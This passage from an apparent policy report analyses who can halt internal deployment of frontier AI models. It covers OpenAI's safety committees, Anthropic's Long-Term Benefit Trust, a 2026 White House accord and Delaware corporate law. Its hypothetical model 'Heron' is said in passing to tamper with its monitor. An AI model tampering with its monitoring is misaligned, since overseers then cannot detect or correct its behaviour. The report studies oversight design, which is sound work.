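Outsiders with a veto could do a great deal of damage by using it badly, and they could impose an expensive halt without paying for any of it. Shareholders can vote out directors and sometimes sue them, but they could do neither to the members of an outside board. The protections that stop a chief executive from dismissing those members also make it harder for anyone else to do so. If the board appoints its own successors, a small group with similar views could keep control indefinitely.

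An article in Just Security calls for oversight that is independent of both governments and companies and "answerable only to the public interest". Some person or body would still have to be able to question board members and remove them. The article proposes several kinds of overseer, including civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users, to act as counterweights. For internal deployment, those groups would first need to learn what the board had decided.

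The comparison should also include the executives who decide now. They answer to directors and shareholders, but not to most of the outsiders who would suffer if Heron caused a disaster. An outside board, even an unelected one, adds people with less reason to ignore that harm.

The board's powers can also be fairly narrow. It could stop or restrict internal use, but not choose the company's products, spend its money or order it to deploy anything. Fixed terms would limit how long members serve, and removal for cause would cover those who took bribes or stopped attending. The board would have to give reasons for each halt and review it by a set date. Someone outside the board could later check whether it had considered the evidence properly.

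Directors could also have a limited power to overrule the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest a contract under which the directors could override a decision if they reached the same voting majority as the ethics board. If five of seven members voted to halt Heron, seven of nine directors would have to vote to restart it. (Six would be only 67%, compared with the board's 71%.)

This would make the board more accountable to the company, but it would offer little protection if the chief executive dominated the directors. The system should therefore stay off until the directors vote, and they should have to give the company's external auditor written reasons for their vote.

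## Safety committees and councils that companies already have

Frontier developers already have people who review dangerous models, so a new oversight board would have to work alongside them. At most companies, these reviewers are executives or staff appointed by executives. It is often unclear how far their rules apply to a model that only employees use.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers. All 12 include some provision for accountability, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These are company promises, and they don't necessarily give any specific person or body the power to halt deployment or development.

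The table below compares the main bodies. "Not stated" means that the company's published documents do not specify the point. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) describe the frameworks those companies had published by the end of 2025.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Reports to | Internal use | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders from several departments | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate | Covers significant internal agents | None; it recommends |
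| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit | Not stated | Board of the nonprofit | Oversees "development and deployment" | Releases; internal use not stated |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Senior staff; full list not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Covers some large-scale internal deployments | Can withhold approval |
| Meta: leadership team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Covers development of the most dangerous models | Decides whether to proceed |
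| Microsoft: executive officers or their delegates | Executives responsible for AI governance | Not stated | Board of directors oversees the process | Not stated | Make the final decision on deployment |
| xAI: no committee named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Conditions for halting deployment; who decides is not stated |
| Anthropic: chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Two managers | Not stated | Board of directors | Risk reports cover unreleased models | Decide whether to proceed |

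Google DeepMind has one of the clearer rules on internal use. Its framework named several internal councils in early 2025, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. That September, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. An internal governance body must find the safety argument adequate before such a deployment begins. Depending on what counts as large-scale, the rule might apply if 400 researchers used Heron, the hypothetical research model from earlier examples, but not if 40 used it in a trial.

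Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the danger, whether or not it plans to release the model. But Meta's own leaders judge whether the danger can be reduced, and Meta's Oversight Board has no part in the process. At Microsoft, executives decide on a recommendation from staff, and the directors oversee the process less closely.

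xAI's commitments are the weakest. Its framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize", and METR's comparison lists conditions under which xAI would halt deployment but none under which it would halt development. If xAI counted an internal research model as still in development, no halting condition would clearly apply.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is the manager in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model may proceed. Above them are the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

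### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI divides the work between a staff group and a committee of directors, much as Apollo's proposal divides it between the IDT and the IDOB. But at OpenAI the chief executive, who ranks between the two, makes the decision.

Before a deployment that the Preparedness Framework covers, staff test the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a report on its capabilities. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It then recommends going ahead, testing further or changing the deployment conditions.

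Under an appendix to OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The same person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". Because their terms are short and renewable, members also depend for reappointment on the person whose plans they review.

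The group also depends on other staff for evidence, and their position may be changing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

The framework does cover some internal use. It applies to significant agents that only employees use if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and the group rules on doubtful cases. Heron would probably qualify. But the specific guidelines for models at the "High" threshold, the lower of two, vary with the type of danger:

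| Capability at the "High" threshold | Guidelines that apply to internal use | Extra guidelines for release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if internal use is large-scale | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed |

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Heron might well reach this threshold, and the guidelines would then require OpenAI to protect it from theft. But for the self-improvement category, they list no safeguards against misuse by staff or misbehavior by Heron itself.

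Two other provisions partly fill this gap. OpenAI may require a report on misalignment if the model can also carry out long tasks without human direction, and a general rule requires adequate safeguards before any covered deployment. The advisory group could cite either when objecting to Heron, though it would have more specific grounds for objecting to a model that was good at hacking.

Under the much stricter rule for the higher, "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but on August 18, 2026, after it had restricted Astra, it was still planning the update. By then, some Astra training and evaluation met OpenAI's new security requirements. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that satisfied the rule, partly because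 the evidence about Astra was still preliminary.

OpenAI did not mention the Safety and Security Committee when it described these measures. The directors may have ordered the August restrictions, approved them, or heard about them afterward.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. The Decoder lists four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

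The committee's routine work has followed the release schedule. Senior managers brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and together with the full board it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* adds that the committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and would receive regular reports on "current and future models". A future model may already be in internal use, so the committee could learn something about internal deployment from those reports. But they might not cover a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

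The Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions and require reports and information from management, but it doesn't include a right to inspect the underlying records. The framework gives the board of directors the power to reverse a decision, so the committee would need the other directors' support to overrule the chief executive this way.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI presents major changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of European law. The framework does not list either body's approval as a condition for using a particular model.

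This framework addresses risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal models only "in some cases". It would cover Heron tampering with its monitor, but probably not an executive using Heron to gain political power while the model followed every instruction. The framework includes a step at which OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes such decisions, and that document assigns them to the chief executive.

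### The committee after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of shares. As long as it keeps those shares, its board can appoint and remove the company's directors.

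OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have objected to its restructuring. These are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Both sets of commitments kept the committee at the nonprofit, separate from the company it oversees.

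The chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. The chair also receives whatever information the company's board regularly receives, along with anything else that board learns about safety and security. If management doesn't tell the company's directors about Heron, this provision gives the chair no separate right to find out.

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other three committee members were directing the company they oversaw. California required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its board, but that director need not join the committee.

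The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. KPBS (2025) reported that the Foundation would hold about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion. If a halt reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion on paper. When CalMatters, a news organization, asked OpenAI how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, the company did not respond.

To address this conflict, the commitments require the company's directors to consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. California's memorandum applies the same rule to the committee's decisions. Directors who followed this rule should count the harm to everyone. In the earlier example of a $140 million halt, that would lower their threshold for stopping a system from a 2.8% chance of disaster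 to 0.28% or less.

### Does the power to halt cover internal use?

The answer depends on three provisions with different wording:

| Power | Wording | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment" | Probably, since development precedes release |
| Approval (California's memorandum only) | "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" | Possibly, depending on earlier practice |
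| Mitigation | Measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | Milder measures probably; a halt is not stated |

The only halt either text mentions is to a release. Both add that the committee may act even where OpenAI's risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release", which suggests that the drafters had launch decisions in mind. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also describes a power to halt a model's release, although this group of critics welcomed the concessions as a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan.

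There is still a reasonable argument for a broader reading, because the committee may require "mitigation measures" and neither text limits those to releases. Taking Heron away from most of its 400 users would be one, and arguably a milder one than blocking a finished product. The approval right could go further, because it covers the company's actions on safety in development as well as deployment. But that right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI had described publicly was mostly about releases.

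The published commitments give the committee explicit power to stop releases, but at best an implied power to stop internal use. Suppose the committee orders OpenAI to switch Heron off. The chief executive could reply that there is no release to halt because nobody plans to release Heron. The committee could answer that its power to require mitigation isn't limited to releases. Both positions are plausible, and no rule in the commitments would keep Heron off during the dispute.

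The Preparedness Framework offers a clearer but slower route. It covers significant internal agents, and the board may reverse the chief executive's decisions about them. But OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, before the nonprofit and the company had separate boards, so it isn't obvious which board would now decide. The nonprofit's board could also replace the company's directors until it found some who would stop Heron, but that is an extreme way to suspend one model.

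OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding "or internal use" to the wording of the committee's halting power. It could also narrow the committee's authority. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change, which gives the attorney general time to object publicly, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, would give each of them a board committee with some safety duties. Of the companies in the first table above, only Microsoft did not sign. The two-page accord has four layers, as summarized by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

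1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

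The accord doesn't single out internal deployment but may still cover it. Because the controls apply during training, the committee should hear about some models long before their release. Whether it would hear about a finished model that only employees use depends on whether the company counts internal use as "deployment".

In Mascellino's summary, none of the four layers gives the committee the power to refuse, suspend or withdraw a model. A committee could argue that it cannot ensure a repair while the faulty system is running, but management could just as easily argue that the repair can proceed alongside normal use. The accord deliberately sets no new regulatory requirements, so the government would have no new rule to enforce in such a dispute. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the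 administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, Stan reports. The minimum standards and the first committee review are due by January 31, 2027.

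The companies committed to the other items but only aim to hold the committee's meeting. Because the items share a deadline, a committee could be reviewing compliance with rules its company adopted the same week. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the first meeting may take place without a completed audit. Even if every company meets the January deadline, four months will have passed since the signing.

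OpenAI would also have to choose which committee fills this role. The Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board. California's memorandum also requires the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. That committee could fit the accord's description too, although the memorandum gives it no power to halt a release. If OpenAI chose it, the Safety and Security Committee, which does have that power, might not see the auditors' reports.

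### Three ways to add a board for internal deployment

A company that already has a safety committee could extend the committee's remit, create a subcommittee for internal systems, or set up a separate body such as the IDOB.

| | Extend the committee | Create a subcommittee | Build a separate body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Existing directors | A few of those directors | Outside experts, officials or a mix |
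| Work needed to set it up | New wording in the committee's charter | New wording and a schedule of delegated powers | A new charter, budget, staff and contract |
| Speed of decisions | Slow if members are part-time | Fast, if members commit the time | Depends on members' terms |
| Independence from directors | None | None | Potentially strong |
| Main weakness | Too much work | Too few people, with similar views | Disputes over whose decision prevails |

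Extending an existing committee's authority to internal use is the quickest option, and it uses powers that the company has already accepted. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution in September 2024 and could presumably widen it the same way, though the contract that gives the committee its approval right might also need amending. Any of the six companies in the accord that are now writing a charter for a new committee could include internal use from the start.

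The difficulty is the workload. If a company used 12 internal systems that each needed the board's approval every 90 days, the committee would have about 49 renewals a year, or nearly one a week, in addition to any new systems, changed permissions or incidents. Four directors with other jobs would probably start to approve renewals without reading them closely.

A subcommittee could handle that volume if its members agreed to meet every week. At OpenAI, it could consist of the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, though one of them would first have to join the committee. They would be more independent of the company than the committee as a whole was in 2025. Either could suspend a system, and both would have to approve a new one before the company used it. The full committee could review their decisions each month. Technical experts could advise them without voting. But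 with only two members, one illness or resignation would stop all approvals, so the subcommittee would need substitutes.

This would work less well at companies whose safety bodies consist of managers. If Google DeepMind's councils or Microsoft's executive officers created a subcommittee, its members would work for the people whose projects they might have to stop. Those companies would first need a committee of independent directors. At Google, Meta and Microsoft, frontier AI is one of many businesses, so directors may have little time for individual internal systems.

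A separate body would be harder to set up, but it is the only one of the three that could restrain the directors. This matters most for preventing concentration of power, since directors might benefit if the company used an internal system to gain political influence. OpenAI's restructuring is a partial precedent, because the company had to agree by contract that a committee outside its board could approve or reject some of its actions. However, that committee belongs to a nonprofit that can replace the company's directors. A new oversight board's authority would come only from its contract, unless the company also gave it some say over who the directors are.

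The company would also need a rule for cases where the two bodies disagree. The existing committee might approve Heron for release while the separate board barred staff from using it to train a successor. The company could follow both decisions, since customers can't reach its training code, and each body could keep authority over its own area. But if the committee ordered wider internal testing before a release and the board had suspended internal use, the company couldn't follow both. The safer rule would be to follow the stricter decision until the two bodies agreed, although either body could then delay a release.

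## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders, elects most of Anthropic's directors. The directors supervise the chief executive, who decides with the responsible scaling officer which models the company may use. The trust does not vote on models, so it can check internal deployment only if warnings reach the trustees through this chain and decisions pass back down it.

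### The trustees and how they get their seats

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. At the close of a funding round, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers, describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

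The trust has five seats of its own, with one-year terms. When one opens, the remaining trustees choose someone in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees own no shares in the company and are meant to be independent of its managers and investors. The membership in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, was:

| Trustee | Background |
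|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defense technology |
| Empty since August 2026 | |

Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. One of the others left in December 2023 and another in April 2024, and the trust added nobody until Fontaine joined in June 2025. The vacant seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, who left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient toward the company as a trustee, but a ban on trustees taking jobs at Anthropic soon after leaving the trust would have prevented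 the move.

Yoshino and Lemos criticized the one-year terms, which do make trustees easier to replace. The problem is milder than at OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate reappoints the Safety Advisory Group, because a trustee at Anthropic depends mainly on the other trustees for another term.

### Who holds the votes after the public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, sets out who controls it from then on. The company kept the same division of control in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. There are five classes of stock:

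| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
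| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover matters that go to all stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders win any of these votes that needs a simple majority, even if every other stockholder opposes them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new stock cannot dilute their 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public investors. The founders' share ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiration date.

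The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, much less than they control. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, at which each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion. If halting an internal model cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $200 million.

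loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong, identifies who elected each director before the offering. The trust chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Stockholders chose the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the president, Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

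The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. The filing gives the trust a majority of the board's authorized seats, but not necessarily a majority of the directors who vote. For about five months, the trust had chosen only three of the six directors.

### How far founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Writing three weeks before the filing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let other stockholders override the trust. Their conclusions differ partly because of timing, since Anthropic created the employees' voting stock for the offering.

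On the choice of directors, the filing supports a limited version of Mowshowitz's claim. In it, Anthropic states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, and that employees' stock carries votes on a few matters. According to 凤凰网, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote.

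So the trust can freely choose three directors, the founders elect three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally require the committee to be independent, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

On this description, the founders couldn't simply put an ally in the designated seat, because the trust still makes the nomination. But suppose the trust nominates someone who wants much stricter limits on Heron, the hypothetical research model from earlier examples. The committee could object, and the employees could then keep that person out. Employees might want to, because the limits would take away a tool they use every day and many of them own shares. But they also know the systems better than most outsiders do, so they might support the trust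 instead.

Changing or abolishing the trust itself is harder. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' agreement, and the majority required would grow over time. By September 2026, according to loops, converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of stock. loops suspected that the trust agreement, which was secret at the time, contained another route.

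Anthropic has since made the trust agreement public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it and the founders' agreement among the exhibits to the company's IPO filing. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the resulting structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree.

The founders' 50.1% also protects the trust well from outside investors, as long as the founders support it. In any vote that counts all general voting power, investors cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. The protection would be much weaker if the founders turned against the trust. If such a vote could abolish it with 75%, the founders would need about half of the other votes (24.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points).

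Their departure would make the trust more powerful. Once the founders' share disappears, the board divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so investors would need several years to replace all the directors they elect. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's stock ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

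### What the trustees would know about an internal model

Suppose Anthropic wants to let 400 of its researchers use Heron, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve. The trustees might learn about it in three ways, but none of them is reliable.

The charter gives the trustees advance notice of some corporate actions, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes as key actions by the board that may materially affect the business. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The right to notice probably wouldn't apply to giving staff access to Heron, because that transfers nothing to anyone outside the company and executives would make the decision without a board vote.

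Anthropic's safety policy provides a second route. An earlier version required the company to send the trust its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. A model that only employees used might never have triggered this requirement. The company now relies on regular risk reports, which also cover unreleased models. According to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, the trust can request an external review of these reports.

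It is less clear that the policy entitles trustees to the full reports. They can read the published versions, but the public August report was vaguer than the private one, and trustees would need the private one to know what to ask an external reviewer to examine.

The reports also arrive late for this purpose. Each can cover half a year, so staff could have used a model for months before the trustees read about it.

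The directors are probably the trustees' best source of information. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so they have some reason to keep the trustees informed. But two part-time directors who run, or used to run, other large organizations are unlikely to read Heron's logs themselves. They would depend on what the executives told them, and might feel obliged to keep some of it confidential.

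| Between | How a warning could get lost | How a decision could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and executives | A team reports Heron's tampering as a minor bug | Executives leave exceptions for urgent projects |
| Executives and directors | The committee receives a reassuring summary | Directors don't want to overrule a chief executive they trust |
| Directors and trustees | Directors treat the matter as confidential or routine | Directors disagree with the trustees |

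### Whether the trust could restrict or halt it

The trust has no direct way to restrict or halt an internal deployment. Its stock lets it choose directors but carries no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust can still obstruct some changes to its own stock, but it would have to rely on the directors it chose for a decision about Heron.

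Those directors would first have to treat the decision as theirs to make. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing does show who can pause a release. These views are compatible if managers hold that authority and have no duty to consult the directors first. Even then, a board can ordinarily overrule its managers, but it has to know about a decision and vote on it.

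Suppose the trustees want Heron halted, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi all vote against it. The result depends on the directors whom the trust elected:

| Trust-elected directors | Votes for and against a halt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four, all in favor | 4–3 | Heron stops |
| Four, one against | 3–4 | Heron keeps running |
| Three in favor, one seat empty | 3–3 | Heron keeps running if the chief executive breaks the tie |

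loops notes that the September charter let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, leaving one of the trust's seats empty helps management as much as filling it with an opponent of the halt. The trust would lose its majority through its own delay.

Even with all four seats filled, the trustees would need all their directors to agree. They could remove a director who didn't, but the nominating committee could challenge the removal if that director held the designated seat. After a removal, the trustees would need a replacement, and the trust had already spent more than five months on Kreps's seat. The threat of removal might change a vote sooner, though a director who gave in would be following the trustees' judgment instead of their own.

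### Protection from shareholders and capacity for safety work

The trust is much better suited to protecting directors from investors. At most listed companies, directors who halted a valuable project would face angry shareholders at the next election. Anthropic warns buyers of its public shares that they generally cannot affect the election of directors. This matters for internal deployment because investors would see the cost of a halt in the company's results but might never hear about the danger it averted.

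Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives directors some freedom to put safety first but does not require them to. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise to humanity.

However, the strongest pressure to keep using Heron might come from inside the company. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as describing a business plan centered on using AI to build better AI, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Halting a model that does AI research would interfere with that plan. The founders are the most committed to it, and they run the company and control most of the general votes. Protecting the board from outside investors doesn't reduce this internal pressure, and it removes one group that might object if the founders misused an internal system to gain power.

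Mowshowitz also describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports that description. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in it. Paul Christiano, a career alignment researcher and one of the original trustees, left in April 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

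Trustees can choose good directors without being able to audit Heron's monitor. Experience of running large institutions may help them judge whether a chief executive is being candid. But they need enough technical advice to recognize when their directors are getting poor information, and that advice should come from people Anthropic cannot dismiss. Frazier calls the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

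Anyone can now read the trust agreement, so the complaint about secret terms is weaker than it was before October. But it is still hard to see how the trustees use their powers. Outsiders don't know whether the trustees have ever asked for an external review, or why Kreps's seat stayed empty for so long. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use it to disclose whether they receive full risk reports and whether they have objected to any internal use. An annual commentary would come too late to stop a particular deployment, but executives might be more careful about one they expected the trustees to mention.

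Few precedents suggest how such a body behaves in a serious dispute. According to Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Besides Anthropic, they are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both have had serious breakdowns. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and Anthropic's trust differs from both.

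The trust could do more about internal deployment without any new powers. It could fill its empty board seat with someone who understands frontier systems well, which would restore its majority and strengthen the safety and risk committee. Its four directors could then propose a rule requiring the committee's approval for large internal deployments. If an ordinary majority of the board is enough to adopt such a rule, the four could pass it even if the other three opposed it.

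## What would make a board's decision legally binding

If the four directors whom Anthropic's trust elects adopted a rule on internal deployments, a later majority could repeal it just as easily. Any oversight board whose authority depends on the company's goodwill has the same weakness. If a board orders Heron, the hypothetical research model, switched off and the chief executive refuses, someone must be able to enforce the order, and the company must not be able to cancel the board's authority first.

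| Source of authority | Who can enforce a halt | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the board of directors | The directors, by instructing or dismissing executives | A majority of the directors | The same day |
| Company charter | Directors, or stockholders in court | Directors and a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more | Days if a few people control the votes, otherwise weeks or months |
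| Trust or special share | The holder, using whatever votes the share carries | Usually nobody without the holder's consent | Depends on the terms |
| Contract | The other party, in court | Both parties together | As soon as both sign |
| Undertaking to a public official | The official, usually in court | The official, by agreeing to a change or declining to enforce | Weeks, or after the next election |
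| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Months or years |

A board resolution is the easiest option to adopt. An executive who ignored it would be defying the directors, who can dismiss them. But members of an outside oversight board couldn't enforce it, and directors who regretted halting a deployment could repeal it the same day. Amending the charter requires a stockholder vote as well as board approval, but this offers little protection from founders who hold most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic.

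Anthropic's trust holds a special share that lets it choose directors. A charter could instead give the holder of such a share a direct veto over internal deployments, which would be faster because the holder wouldn't have to replace any directors. States have the resources to enforce undertakings like those OpenAI gave two attorneys general, but the next attorney general may have other priorities.

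If a developer breached its contract with an outside oversight board by keeping Heron running, the board would lose no money, so a court that awarded only damages might award almost nothing. The contract should therefore entitle the board to an injunction, a court order to stop. Fixing a large payment in advance would help less, because courts refuse to enforce sums they regard as penalties. The board must also be a legal entity, such as a nonprofit corporation, or it cannot sign the contract or sue.

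Even an urgent court hearing can take several days. At the earlier example's rate of 10,000 agent-hours a day, Heron would run for another 50,000 agent-hours during a five-day dispute. Whichever document a company uses should require it to switch the system off before disputing the board's decision.

### Outsiders with a veto under Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, reincorporated in Texas in 2024, so other rules apply to it.) Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the directors manage the company or supervise those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors can delegate most of their powers to a committee, but only directors can be voting members. An oversight board that includes outside experts therefore needs another legal basis for its veto.

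The Moelis litigation tested whether a contract can create binding approval rights over a company's decisions. Ken Moelis founded an investment bank and was its chief executive and majority stockholder. Shortly before the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that gave him approval rights over most company decisions, according to HSF Kramer (2026). A stockholder challenged the agreement nearly nine years later.

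Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down many provisions of the Moelis stockholder agreement in February 2024. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the Chancery court found that the provisions gave Moelis authority that the statute reserves for directors. The court declared them void, so the stockholder's long delay in suing could not save them.

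That ruling prompted a change in the law later that year, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. The new section 122(18) lets a company agree with its stockholders to limit its own actions or to get someone's approval first. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the company can do this only if it could have put the same provision in its charter.

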